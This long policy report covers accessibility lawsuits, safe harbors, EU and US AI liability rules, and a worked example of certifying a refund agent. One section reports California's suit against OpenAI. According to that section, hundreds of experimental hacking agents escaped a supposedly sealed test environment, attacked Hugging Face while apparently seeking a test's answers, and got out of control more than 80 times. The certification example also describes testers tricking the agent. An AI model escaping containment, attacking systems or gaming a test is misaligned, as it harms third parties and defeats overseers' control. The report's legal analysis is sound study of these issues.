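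People disagree about what the suits have achieved. The case in their favour starts with Title III, which lets private plaintiffs win a court order and lawyers' fees but no damages. Few people could afford to sue a company like Domino's for five years without the prospect of recovering fees, and after the Justice Department dropped its plans for a rule in 2017, most enforcement of the duty came from private suits. Target and Domino's both changed their sites under pressure from such suits.

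Critics object to how the money is divided. According to UsableNet, the vast majority of suits settle before trial, damages are typically in four or five figures where the law allows them, and lawyers' fees make up most of the cost. Even in the Target case, which changed a major site, the court awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers about $3.7 million. A business that can settle for less than the price of an audit has a reason to settle and leave its site unchanged.

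The number of repeat suits gives the critics some support. Of the cases that UsableNet counted in 2025, 28 percent were against companies that plaintiffs had already sued. Some of those companies had presumably paid settlements without repairing their sites. But a company can also be sued again after making an honest effort, because a private settlement binds only the people who signed it. The restaurant chain Hooters, for example, had settled with one blind customer and promised to improve its site, and it argued that this barred a second customer's nearly identical suit. An appeals court disagreed in 2018, because Hooters had not shown that it had made the improvements and the second customer had no power to enforce a promise made to the first.

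WebAIM's yearly survey cannot show whether lawsuits make websites more accessible. The share of home pages with detected failures fell by only about two percentage points between 2019 and 2026, while plaintiffs filed more than 19,000 federal suits. But 3,117 suits a year could reach at most 0.3 percent of the million sites surveyed, many of which belong to owners outside the United States, so the share would hardly change even if every defendant fixed every failure. A better test would follow sites that plaintiffs sued, and similar sites that they did not, for a few years after the first complaint.

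French disability groups used a different approach when the European Accessibility Act's duties took effect. In July 2025 two associations, ApiDV and Droit Pluriel, gave four supermarket chains, Auchan, Carrefour, E.Leclerc and Picard, formal notice to make their online shopping accessible by September. In November they went to court to seek urgent orders. When associations choose a few large defendants and ask for repairs, people are less likely to suspect them of suing for a settlement, but this approach reaches far fewer sites.

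### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack by the company's own AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Hundreds of agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts the number at about 700 and reports that, according to Hugging Face, the agents seemed to be after the answers to a cybersecurity test.

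The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their usual protections, and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It says OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards.

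OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. The company also said it has since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53, the more specific law on frontier AI. None of the statutes it cites describes an adequate test environment, so OpenAI could object, as Domino's did, that nobody told it what to build. A court that followed the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would probably reject that objection. OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, by the state's account, and had assured the public that its test environments would contain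 its models. It would struggle to argue that it did not know it had to keep its agents from breaking into other companies.

Two differences from the Domino's case could matter, however. First, a judge applying the ADA can compare what a blind customer gets with what other customers get, but there is no such comparison for "adequate" safeguards. Second, liability under Title III depends on the result, so it didn't matter how hard Domino's had tried. A public nuisance in California must be a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, and whether running a risky test was unreasonable depends on what the company knew and what more it could have done. The attack alone does not prove that the safeguards were inadequate, just as a break-in does not prove that a bank had poor locks. The ignored warnings are therefore more important to the state's case than the number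 of agents involved.

Pusateri's point about other laboratories might help OpenAI, because if every laboratory's agents sometimes escape, perhaps nobody yet knows how to contain them. But common practice is not a complete defence in American law. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried them. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt available precautions. It also did not help Domino's that nearly every website has accessibility faults. The other laboratories' failures would help OpenAI more if it could show that a better-sealed environment was not available in July, but its later decision to build more isolated ones suggests that one was.

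The state's nuisance claim also has to involve the public, not only Hugging Face. OpenAI says that the incident did not affect its own customers' data. The state answers that any computer connected to the internet could be next. It cites later discoveries of similar attacks, including some on foreign government databases that hold health information. It also cites OpenAI's admission to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By then OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. A court can judge that gap more easily than the adequacy of a safeguard, because it can compare what a company told the public with what it knew, as the FTC did with accessiBe.

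The size of any penalty is just as uncertain. The law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the state has sued two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If each misleading statement to each reader counted, the total could be very large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one, counting individual pieces of marketing as violations.

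It is harder to predict what the judge could order OpenAI to do. Bernal could order Domino's to follow WCAG 2.0, but no comparable document exists for containing AI agents, and an order to use "adequate safeguards" would leave the company and the court to argue again over what "adequate" means after the next incident. The judge could reuse some terms from the accessibility decrees, such as an outside evaluator, a fixed time to repair reported faults, and a duty to test at set intervals. A repair period suits a button with no label for screen readers better than an agent that is attacking a hospital, so an order would also need a rule for stopping a test immediately. OpenAI may argue by then that it has already made the changes, as Target had by 2007. No court has yet ruled on any part of the case.

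Four days before the state sued, four nonprofit groups filed a broader case under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, and the groups want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. A judge who agreed would have to decide what the companies must show before they could resume development.

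## Granting a safe harbor

A judge decides whether safeguards were adequate only after something has gone wrong. Lawmakers can settle part of that question in advance with a safe harbor, a rule that protects from liability anyone who has done a specified thing. Website owners want this protection enough to buy overlays that only seem to offer it. The minimal-impact rule comes close to being a safe harbor for US governments, but a county has to prove for each failure that the impact was minimal.

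Safe harbors differ mainly in how an owner qualifies for protection. An owner may qualify by having met an older standard, following a standard on an official list, or repairing a fault soon after somebody reports it.

### Meeting an older standard

The ADA's 1991 building standards allowed a light switch to be up to 54 inches above the floor if a wheelchair user could reach it from the side. The Department of Justice lowered the limit to 48 inches in its 2010 standards, but gave a safe harbor to owners who had followed the old rule. A switch that met the 1991 standards may stay where it is if the owner has not altered it since 15 March 2012. A switch that never met the 1991 standards has to meet the 2010 standards as far as this is "readily achievable", according to the text that Corada republishes. State and local governments have a similar safe harbor, set out in ILRU's *Public Entities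 Existing Facilities*.

The protection applies to each element separately, and only to elements that the 1991 standards covered. Those standards had no specifications for swimming pools, so hotels with existing pools had no safe harbor and had to install lifts or sloped entries where they readily could. After hotel owners protested, the Department moved the deadline for existing pools from March 2012 to the end of January 2013.

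Section 508 has a similar provision for federal agencies' technology, which had to meet WCAG 2.0 from 18 January 2018. *Update Agency Policies* quotes the text, which exempts any component that complied with the earlier standard and that the agency has not altered since that date. According to *Determine ICT Exceptions*, an alteration is a change that affects interoperability, the user interface or access to information. An agency could leave a 2012 benefits form unchanged if it met the old standard, but adding a field would end the protection for at least that part of the form. The agency must also be able to show that the form met the old standard. The US Access Board, which writes the Section 508 standards, reprinted the old standard as an appendix for this purpose, as it explains in the *Preamble to the Final Rule*.

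Both provisions depend on a requirement that an owner can fully meet. An inspector can measure the height of a switch once, and it will stay the same. Web pages change often, so most of them lose the protection quickly. A page keeps it only while nobody changes the page, which gives an agency a small reason to leave it alone. There seems to be no evidence on the outcomes of either safe harbor, such as a count of how many old items it protects or how many repairs owners put off to keep the protection.

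### Following a listed standard

The European Commission asks a standards body to write a harmonised standard and then lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Anyone who follows the listed text gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that a product meets the law, in the respects the standard covers, until somebody shows otherwise. For public bodies' websites, the listed standard is EN 301 549, which includes the Level A and AA criteria of WCAG 2.1.

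A municipality can learn from the presumption which criteria to work on, something it could not learn from a word like "understandable". But a site gets the full presumption only if it meets every criterion that applies to it. A village with ten pages can show that its site does, but a city with 50,000 pages cannot, for the same reason that it cannot prove full conformance. Even the Commission's main website is only partially compliant. The presumption therefore helps owners of small sites most, although they need it least.

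A safe harbor also ties the law to a dated text. A public body can ignore the nine criteria that WCAG 2.2 added and keep the presumption. This particularly disadvantages people with cognitive disabilities, because the testability policy kept most of their needs out of WCAG. If a site passes every criterion but a resident with a learning disability still cannot understand it, the resident has to overcome the presumption.

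The Commission made this listing under the directive on public bodies. Private companies have had their own accessibility duties under the European Accessibility Act since June 2025, and the Commission asked for a revised EN 301 549 to support those duties. Until the Journal lists the revised version under the Act, an online shop that follows the current version has good evidence of compliance but no presumption of it.

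Member states check samples of public websites, but these checks cannot isolate the effect of the presumption, because it applies to every public body in the EU and so there is no comparison group.

Members of the US Congress tried to solve the problem of large sites by accepting less than full compliance. Under the *Online Accessibility Act*, a 2021 House bill, a business website would have complied with the law if it was in "substantial compliance" with WCAG 2.0 Level AA or a later version. The Access Board would have defined that phrase. A business whose site fell short could still have complied by offering an "alternative means of access". The Domino's telephone line was an alternative of this kind. The lawyer Lainey Feingold objected on LFLegal that owners could choose an outdated version of WCAG, and she considered the option of offering an alternative far worse. Neither this bill nor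 its 2020 predecessor became law.

### Repairing the fault in time

Four states have passed laws against what they call abusive website lawsuits. In three of them, Kansas, Utah and Missouri, a business that responds quickly to a complaint gets a rebuttable presumption that the customer's lawsuit is abusive, meaning the court treats it as abusive unless the customer proves otherwise.

| State | In force since | What earns the protection | When it ends |
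|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas | April 2023 | A good-faith attempt to repair within 30 days, and a completed repair within 90 | When the Justice Department issues Title III web standards |
| Utah | 6 May 2026 | A good-faith attempt within 30 days, or a completed repair within 90 | 1 July 2031 |
| Missouri | 28 August 2026 | "Substantial steps" and a completed repair, both within 90 days | Mostly as in Kansas |
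| Georgia | 1 July 2026 | Nothing; the customer must lose the accessibility case | No end date |

Suppose a blind customer writes to a shop on 1 March about an unlabelled checkout button and a date picker that doesn't work with a screen reader. The shop labels the button within a week and starts on the date picker, but doesn't finish it until 15 June, 106 days after the letter. Under the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *Abusive website access litigation*, the shop gains the presumption in the first month and loses it after day 90. The Missouri General Assembly's *Act Against Abusive Website or Web Content Access Litigation* (2026) would also leave the shop without protection. The shop keeps the presumption under the Utah Legislature's *Disability Litigation Amendments* (2026), which require either an attempt or a repair. It would keep it even if it had made an honest attempt in the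 first month and then given up.

Missouri's law calls its provision a "Safe Harbor", but the shop can still be sued. LoPresti (2026), in *ADA demand letter*, notes that none of the four laws bars or pauses a federal ADA claim. The shop has to bring a separate lawsuit against the customer or the customer's lawyers and persuade a court that the ADA claim was mainly meant to get money. If the shop wins, the court may award its legal fees for both cases, plus punitive damages or sanctions of up to three times those fees (in Utah, three times fees and costs). Vu (2026), in *Missouri Passes Law to Deter Abusive Website Litigation*, a post on the blog of the defence firm Seyfarth Shaw, expects some defendants to hesitate to pay for two lawsuits. The state attorney general can sue on their behalf, which Vu thinks could make more of a difference.

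Missouri's wording is also broader than it needs to be. A defendant who starts repairs after a notice gets a presumption that "any subsequent claim" about website access is abusive. Read literally, this wording would let a shop that fixed one customer's checkout button use the presumption against a different customer who cannot use the returns form. A court might limit the presumption to the fault in the notice, since the same provision withdraws it if the shop does not correct that fault. Kansas has a safeguard against misuse that the other states lack. If its attorney general determines in writing that a lawsuit is not abusive, and the customer attaches that determination to the petition, the court presumes the same unless the shop proves otherwise.

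Georgia dropped the cure period from its bill. According to LoPresti, the enacted text follows the committee version of the Georgia General Assembly's *H. B. 1470* (2026). It makes a customer who loses an accessibility case, and the customer's lawyer, pay the business at least $10,000 plus its legal fees. Illinois Lawyer Now's *Enacted Georgia Legislation with Implications Everywhere* (2026) predicts that this requirement will probably not survive a legal challenge. One likely objection is that federal courts usually make a losing ADA plaintiff pay the other side's fees only if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable or groundless. By contrast, a law like Georgia's would have made Juan Carlos Gil pay the grocery chain Winn-Dixie at least $10,000 if the appeals court's ruling against him had stood, even though two of the four judges who considered his claim agreed with him.

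Almost nothing is known about how these laws work in practice. Vu found no lawsuits filed under the Kansas law, but Kansas had few website cases to begin with. LoPresti found no published decision applying any of the four laws by July 2026. Missouri, which had 121 website lawsuits in 2024 and 2025, will be a better test, but Vu reports that a single plaintiff, represented by one firm, filed all of them. If the lawsuits stop, the cause could be the new law or a change in that plaintiff's plans.

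Under the Kansas and Missouri laws, the protection mostly ends if the Justice Department issues web standards for businesses. Missouri's expiry clause omits individual residents. Kansas lawmakers gave the lack of such standards as the reason for their law. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026), a law firm's blog, does not expect a rule for businesses under the current administration, so the protection may last for some time. Missouri also protects its own counties and agencies, although they will have a definite list of criteria to meet from April 2027.

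### Good faith and prior inspection

A Colorado law required public agencies' websites to meet accessibility standards by 1 July 2024 and let people sue agencies that failed. Weeks before the deadline, lawmakers passed an act that gave an agency immunity for another year if it showed good-faith efforts to comply or to resolve a complaint (Colorado General Assembly, *Grace Period Noncompliance Digital Accessibility*, 2024). According to LoPresti, the agency also had to post quarterly progress reports and set up a process for complaints. CIRSA's *Understanding Good Faith Efforts Extension to Technology Accessibility Standards* describes this provision as a defence for local governments.

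A small town could finish these tasks, such as publishing four reports and naming a contact, but it could never show that its site had no faults. The immunity ended on 1 July 2025 and never applied to businesses or to federal claims. No published evidence shows whether agencies that used it fixed more faults than they otherwise would have.

California's existing protection starts even earlier, before anyone complains, but it covers only buildings. A business can hire a certified access specialist to inspect its premises. If the inspection comes before any claim or demand letter, the business is not liable for minimum damages for 120 days for the violations in the specialist's report, according to LegiScan's *CA AB649*. In 2026 legislators disagreed about whether to extend this system or replace it with a simpler cure period.

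State senator Roger Niello wanted the simpler safe harbor. His bill (LegiScan, *CA SB84*) would have given a business with 50 or fewer employees 120 days after receiving a letter listing violations to fix them before it owed damages or legal fees. Niello became interested in the subject because of a quadriplegic man in his district who had filed thousands of lawsuits against small businesses, according to Wolffe (2026), in *Most California senators supported this ADA lawsuit bill. It died anyway*. The Senate passed the bill overwhelmingly, but it died when the chair of an Assembly committee declined to hold a hearing.

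The committee preferred AB 649, which would have protected businesses for much longer if they paid for an inspection and made the repairs. Disability groups came to support it, but Niello objected that the state had too few inspectors. This bill failed too. GovBuddy's *AB 649* (2026) records that a committee held it back on 13 August.

### Federal bills

On 15 February 2018 the House of Representatives voted 225 to 192 to pass H.R. 620, a bill to create a cure period for buildings, according to DREDF (2018), a disability rights organisation that condemned the result. The University of Delaware's *ADA Education and Reform Act* (2018) reports that the bill went no further because Senator Tammy Duckworth and 42 other Democrats said they would filibuster it.

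Later bills have tried to cover websites. Under the 2021 Online Accessibility Act, a customer would have had to wait 90 days for the business and then up to 180 more for the Justice Department before suing. In 2026 a congressman proposed 180 days for the business and 360 for the Department. Klein (2026), in *Bill Introduced To Curb ADA Online Accessibility Lawsuits*, supports the bill but notes that it does not say when the customer may sue.

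The *ACCESS Act of 2026*, which four House members introduced in April, is more moderate. It would give a business 60 days to describe its planned repairs and another 60 to make them. If circumstances beyond the business's control caused a delay, "substantial progress" would be enough. The bill would also order a study of whether WCAG 2.0, an accessibility widget or a telephone number would provide reasonable access. The FTC's tests of accessiBe and the evidence about the Domino's phone line already partly answer the questions about widgets and telephone numbers.

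A related bill with a 30-day period has made more progress. LegiScan's *ADA 30 Days to Comply Act* (2025) shows that a House committee approved it by 16 votes to 8 in March 2026 and lists no later step as of 1 September. The American Council of the Blind (2026) notes that the bill covers only architectural barriers. Disability groups criticised it because it also protects businesses that have made substantial progress but have not finished removing barriers. In a letter quoted in AM 1070 The Answer's *U.S. House committee votes to limit ‘drive-by’ ADA lawsuits*, they wrote that "progress, rather than access, would become the new goal" of Title III.

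### Whether safe harbors help

A safe harbor encourages investment because owners know when a piece of work is finished. If the 1991 building standards had given no lasting protection, owners might have waited for the next standards instead of installing switches at the approved height. A detailed notice also turns the undefined duty in Title III into a short list of problems to fix. A shop owner who has never heard of screen readers can act on a letter about an unlabelled checkout button, but not on a duty to provide "full and equal enjoyment". A cure period makes it harder to profit from suits that mainly produce settlements.

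The strongest argument against cure periods is that they give owners a reason to put off repairs until a letter arrives. Suppose repairs cost *C*, a lawsuit costs a further *S*, and the chance of a lawsuit is *q*. An owner who waits can expect to pay *q* × (*C* + *S*), so repairing now is cheaper whenever that exceeds *C*. With repairs at $10,000, a lawsuit at $20,000 and a 40 percent chance of one, waiting costs $12,000 on average, which is $2,000 more than repairing now. If a cure period removes the cost of the lawsuit, waiting costs only *q* × *C*, or $4,000. That is always less than *C*, so an owner who cares only about money will wait for the letter. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 84* analysis makes the same point, and Curtis Decker of the National Disability Rights Network made it about the first Online Accessibility Act in SHRM's *Bill to Establish Web Accessibility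 Guidelines Fails to Pass*.

But the argument depends on *q*. Plaintiffs file only a few thousand federal website suits a year, and the United States has millions of business websites. If *q* is 1 percent, a lawsuit would have to cost 99 times as much as the repairs for early repair to save money. Most owners therefore have little financial reason to repair early even without a cure period, so adding one would change little for them. It would matter more for online shops and restaurants, which plaintiffs sue far more often.

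The owner also has to fix only the faults listed in the letter. If a customer lists an unlabelled button and a broken date picker, the owner can fix those two and leave a faulty returns form as it is. The next customer then has to find that fault, describe it in enough detail and wait again. The American Council of the Blind's *Urge Congress to Oppose the ACCESS Act of 2026* (2026) warns that customers could wait at least 120 days without access or the right to sue. A blind person who wants tickets for a concert in three weeks would have no remedy in time.

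Disability Rights California and its allies argued that no civil rights law requires a victim to send a warning letter and wait months before suing. This is true of letters to the violator, although US workers who allege discrimination usually have to file with a federal agency before suing. A speaker in the 2018 House debate called private lawsuits the ADA's key enforcement tool (Congressional Record, 2018). Delaying those lawsuits therefore weakens the ADA more than it would weaken a law that a regulator enforces.

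The California inspection scheme avoids much of this problem because a business has to act before it receives a complaint. A similar scheme for websites would need inspectors who reach the same verdicts, and experienced WCAG evaluators often disagree. The protection would also need to expire, because websites change much faster than buildings.

### The AI Act's presumptions

The EU's AI Act gives high-risk systems the same kind of presumption that websites get. A company that makes CV-ranking software and follows a listed harmonised standard will not have to prove separately that the software meets the requirements the standard covers. The EU postponed the duties partly because the standards bodies were late in writing those standards.

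How much the presumption protects a company depends on the standard's wording. If a standard tells the company how to measure accuracy but lets it choose the threshold, the company can finish the measurements and still have to defend its threshold as "appropriate". The company can also lose the benefit of the presumption if a regulator proves that the system breaks the law anyway, or if the Commission withdraws the listing after an objection from a member state. Under Article 82, a regulator can order changes to a system that complies with the Act if it still endangers people's health, safety or rights. The presumption therefore helps a company avoid a finding that it broke the law, but does not guarantee that it can keep selling the system.

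The Act also has a legacy provision, Article 111, which exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. US agencies can claim their exemption only for technology that met an earlier standard, but the Act sets no such condition for AI systems. The provision also gives companies a reason to leave old systems unchanged, which could mean leaving a known bias uncorrected if fixing it required a significant redesign.

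### What signing the EU Code does

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard. The Act lets developers of general-purpose models "rely on" an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but it reserves the presumption of conformity for the standard. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

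The benefits are mostly practical. The Commission has said it will focus its supervision of signatories on whether they keep their commitments, and it can take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the first year, the Commission promised to treat signatories who had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That leniency ended on 2 August 2026, when its power to fine these developers took effect.

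A company that does not sign has the same duties and must show by other means that it meets them. Meta refused to sign in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show separately that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

A signatory can finish some of its commitments, such as writing a safety framework and sending the AI Office a report on each model. But it also has to keep risk at a level it can defend as acceptable, and the Code lets it set that level. A signatory that files every document on time can therefore still be in breach if the Commission finds its reasoning about risk inadequate.

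### Defences in Texas, Colorado and California

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits a few AI practices, such as intentionally designing a system to encourage self-harm. Only the state attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation itself, for example through adversarial testing. Discovering the violation through an internal review also counts if the company "substantially complies" with the latest version of the generative AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, or with another recognised framework.

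To use this defence, a company must have found the problem as well as followed NIST's framework, though people often describe it as protection for following the framework alone. Substantial compliance is also hard to establish, because NIST wrote the profile as voluntary guidance with more than 200 suggested actions, many of which do not apply to a given company. Since the main prohibitions require intent, a developer who discovers an accidental harm may not need the defence.

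Texas also has a cure period, which is easier to use. The attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice before suing, and cannot sue if the company fixes the violation and explains in writing how it did so and what it changed to prevent another. Unlike a cure period under Title III, this one does not restrict victims' right to sue, because the Texas law does not let victims sue.

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have gone further than the Texas one. It required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, presumed that developers who followed its detailed rules had taken such care, and offered a defence to those who found and cured violations while following NIST's framework or an equivalent. The legislature delayed the law and then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new version, which starts in January 2027, drops the duty of reasonable care and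 the related defence. It mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system has influenced an important decision about them, explain unfavourable results and offer human review, and it gives companies 60 days to cure a violation. Companies can fully meet most of these duties, so they have less need of a safe harbor. But people lose a general duty of care that might have covered discrimination the notices do not reveal.

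California's SB 53 has a small safe harbor for incident reports. The state may designate a federal reporting rule as an adequate substitute, and a developer that chooses to follow it counts as complying with the state's reporting rule. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also breaks SB 53. This protection is easy to check because it depends on whether the developer sent the report.

### Protection from private verifiers

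California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have had the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models. A developer sued over an injury or property damage could have used a valid certificate as a defence. The bill did not become law in that form. Its main backer, the nonprofit Fathom, has promoted the idea in other states, usually with a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care instead of a complete defence.

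An injured person who can prove that the certified model was dangerous and that the developer knew it still loses if certification is a complete defence, but can win if it creates only a rebuttable presumption. Either way, the developer can fully meet the requirement by getting the certificate, but the verifier, whom the developer pays, must first decide what counts as safe enough.

### A federal proposal

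Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a federal safe harbor in June 2025. Under the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, a developer would have immunity from civil suits over errors its AI made while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, was using it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card and the specification for how the model should behave. It would lose the immunity if it acted recklessly, or if it failed to update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new kind of failure. Congress has not passed the bill.

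| Protection | What the developer must show | How it can lose the protection | Can it finish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, harmonised standard | That it followed the listed text | A regulator proves a breach, or the Commission withdraws the listing | Only if the standard sets the thresholds |
| AI Act, Code of Practice | That it kept its commitments | The Commission finds a breach | The documents, but not "acceptable" risk |
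| Texas, internal review | That it found the violation and substantially follows a recognised framework | It falls behind the latest version | Not clearly |
| Texas and Colorado, cure period | That it repaired the violation | It misses the deadline | Usually |
| SB 813, as introduced | A valid certificate | The certificate lapses or the verifier withdraws it | Yes, once someone defines "safe enough" |
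| Lummis bill | Published, current documents | Recklessness or a late update | Yes, for each version |

Of the conditions in the table, the Lummis bill's has the clearest point of full compliance, but it also leaves the most harm without a remedy against the developer. A company could truthfully disclose that its model misses one tumour in twenty on chest scans, keep the disclosure up to date and owe nothing to the patients whose tumours it missed. Those patients could still sue their doctors, who would have to explain why they relied on a tool with a published error rate.

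## Certifying an AI system, step by step

An error rate that a company publishes for its own product is only as reliable as the company's testing. Buyers and regulators therefore often want a certificate, a signed statement from an outsider who has checked the product against stated requirements.

The steps below use the hypothetical example of an online shop whose AI agent handles 100,000 refund claims a month. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and pays the refund, refuses it or passes the claim to a member of staff. It can pay up to $50 on its own. The shop hires an outside certifier.

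### Step 1: Fix the scope and the version

The certifier and the shop first write down what the certificate covers. Naming the AI model is not enough, because other parts of the system can change its behaviour while the model stays the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists several of these parts, including the company's standing instructions to the model, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the sources it searches and the tools it can use. An agent that can pay out up to $50 poses a different risk from the same agent with a limit of $5,000.

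The certifier therefore records the model version, the instructions, the refund policy, the payment limit, the languages and the date. It also checks that customers deal with the same setup the shop prepared for the test.

W3C's conformance claim likewise states a date, a version and the pages it covers. Web auditors also don't let a county leave out a payment form because it is awkward. For the refund agent, the awkward cases might be claims in Spanish or claims about goods from outside sellers. If the shop wants to exclude the claims that cause its staff the most trouble, the scope is becoming too narrow. A narrow scope can also leave out a riskier system. The shop might use the same model to help customers recover their accounts, where one mistake could give a stranger access. A certificate for the refund agent would be accurate, but it would mislead anyone who thought it covered all of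 the shop's AI use.

### Step 2: Sort the requirements

The certifier then decides what kind of evidence could settle each requirement.

| Requirement | Class | How the certifier settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Every refusal includes a link to a human review | Machine check | A script searches all refusals in the log |
| Customers can understand why the agent refused | Judgement | Two trained readers, with a third to break ties |
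| Nobody can talk the agent into a refund the shop doesn't owe | Unbounded | Replace it with a limit on each loss and a stated number of attempted tricks |
| The agent resists the tricks that fraudsters use now | Moving state of the art | A dated list of tricks |

WCAG lost its checkpoint on clear language because of W3C's testability policy, and AI certifiers should avoid a similar loss. A certifier who kept only the requirements a script can check would pass an agent whose refusals nobody understands. The warning sign is that the list gets shorter with each draft because its drafters drop the requirements that need judgement. pawn002 saw a related problem among users of the contrast tool, who learned which colours passed without learning why.

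### Step 3: Set a tolerance for each severity

A single pass mark would repeat the flaw in France's percentage score, which gives every criterion the same weight. The certifier and the shop instead sort failures by their effect on people. Minor failures include asking for a receipt the customer has already sent, or paying a refund that is a dollar short. Severe failures include sending one customer's address to another, or refusing a valid claim and closing the customer's account.

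They set the tolerance for minor failures at 1 percent of claims and agree that the whole range of plausible rates, not just the rate in the sample, must be below that.

Severe failures are harder to certify because the shop wants a tolerance of zero, and no sample can show that a rate is zero. The certifier therefore requires that the sample contain no severe failures and that, wherever possible, a barrier outside the model prevent each kind of severe failure. For example, if the agent's software gives it access only to the record of the customer who is writing, it cannot reveal anyone else's address, whatever the model does. A barrier like this replaces an open-ended requirement with one that an engineer can check.

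The shop has an interest in calling failures minor. In pawn002's view, the people affected by a standard's failures need seats in the group that writes it, because a comment period lets them speak but not decide. Here that group could include customers whose claims the agent wrongly refused. The clearest warning sign at this step is someone reclassifying a failure from severe to minor after the results come in. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results.

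### Step 4: Sample and test

The certifier draws 3,000 claims at random from the previous month's log, and people review each one. At five minutes a claim, that takes 250 hours. They find nine minor failures and no severe ones.

Nine in 3,000 is 0.3 percent, but another random sample would probably have produced a slightly different count, so the certifier works out which true rates could plausibly have produced nine failures. If the true rate were 0.14 percent, a sample this size would contain nine or more failures only 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were 0.57 percent, the sample would contain nine or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time. The range from 0.14 to 0.57 percent is the 95 percent confidence interval, or between about 140 and 570 minor failures a month. The whole range is below the 1 percent tolerance, so the agent passes. With a tolerance of 0.5 percent, the sample's rate would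 have passed but the top of the range would not, which is why the two sides had to agree in advance which of them would decide the result.

Finding no severe failures is much weaker evidence. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent, which is 100 severe failures a month. Lowering that limit to ten a month would take 30,000 claims with no severe failures and 2,500 hours of reviewing. Lowering it to one a month would take 300,000 such claims, which is three months of the shop's entire traffic. So the barriers from step 3 matter more than a larger sample.

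The certifier also tests the reviewers by planting 50 severe failures among the claims. In the example, the reviewers catch all 50. If they had caught only 40, the limit would have risen to about 125 a month.

Web auditors combine random pages with pages they choose, and the certifier samples the refund agent's claims the same way. Suppose ten claims a month concern a customer who has died. A random sample of 3,000 claims has about a 26 percent chance of including any of them, so the certifier adds some deliberately. It also hires testers to try to trick the agent. In 500 attempts, they get four refunds that the shop did not owe, none above $50. The certifier reports these results separately because they do not show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

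The test goes wrong if the shop chooses the claims, or if failures are removed from the count once the shop repairs them. Suppose seven of the nine minor failures came from one misread return deadline, and the shop corrects it. The certifier cannot then report two failures in 3,000, because the corrected system is a new version and needs its own sample.

### Step 5: Word the certificate

The certificate might read:

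> From 1 to 26 March 2027 we tested version 4.2 of the shop's refund agent, with the settings in Annex A. We reviewed 3,000 claims, drawn at random from the 100,000 that the agent handled in February. We found nine minor failures, or 0.3 percent, and the true rate is probably between 0.14 and 0.57 percent. We found no severe failures, but up to 100 a month could still occur. In 500 attempts to trick the agent, our testers obtained four refunds that the shop did not owe, none above $50. We did not test claims in languages other than English. The shop paid for this work. The certificate expires on 30 September 2027, or earlier if the shop makes a change listed in Annex B.

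A certifier's claims have to stay within what it tested. For example, the FTC brought a case against accessiBe, a seller that promised more than its tests supported.

| The certifier may write | The certifier may not write |
|---|---|
| "We found no severe failures in 3,000 random claims" | "The agent makes no severe errors" |
| "The minor failure rate is probably between 0.14 and 0.57 percent" | "The agent is 99.7 percent safe" |
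| "Our testers succeeded in 4 of 500 attempts to trick the agent" | "The agent is secure against fraud" |
| "Version 4.2 met the requirements in Annex C in March 2027" | "The shop's AI complies with the law" |

Brundage and colleagues suggest similar wording for a short audit of a powerful model. Their example begins "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence", which tells readers how long the auditors worked and what access they had. (An API lets outside software use the model.) Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to list what they left out and why, including any access the company denied.

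Problems at this step usually start when the marketing department reduces a paragraph of findings to a badge that reads "Certified safe AI". The certifier can require the badge to link to the full text, and withdraw it if the shop removes the link.

### Step 6: Set the expiry date and the triggers for a new test

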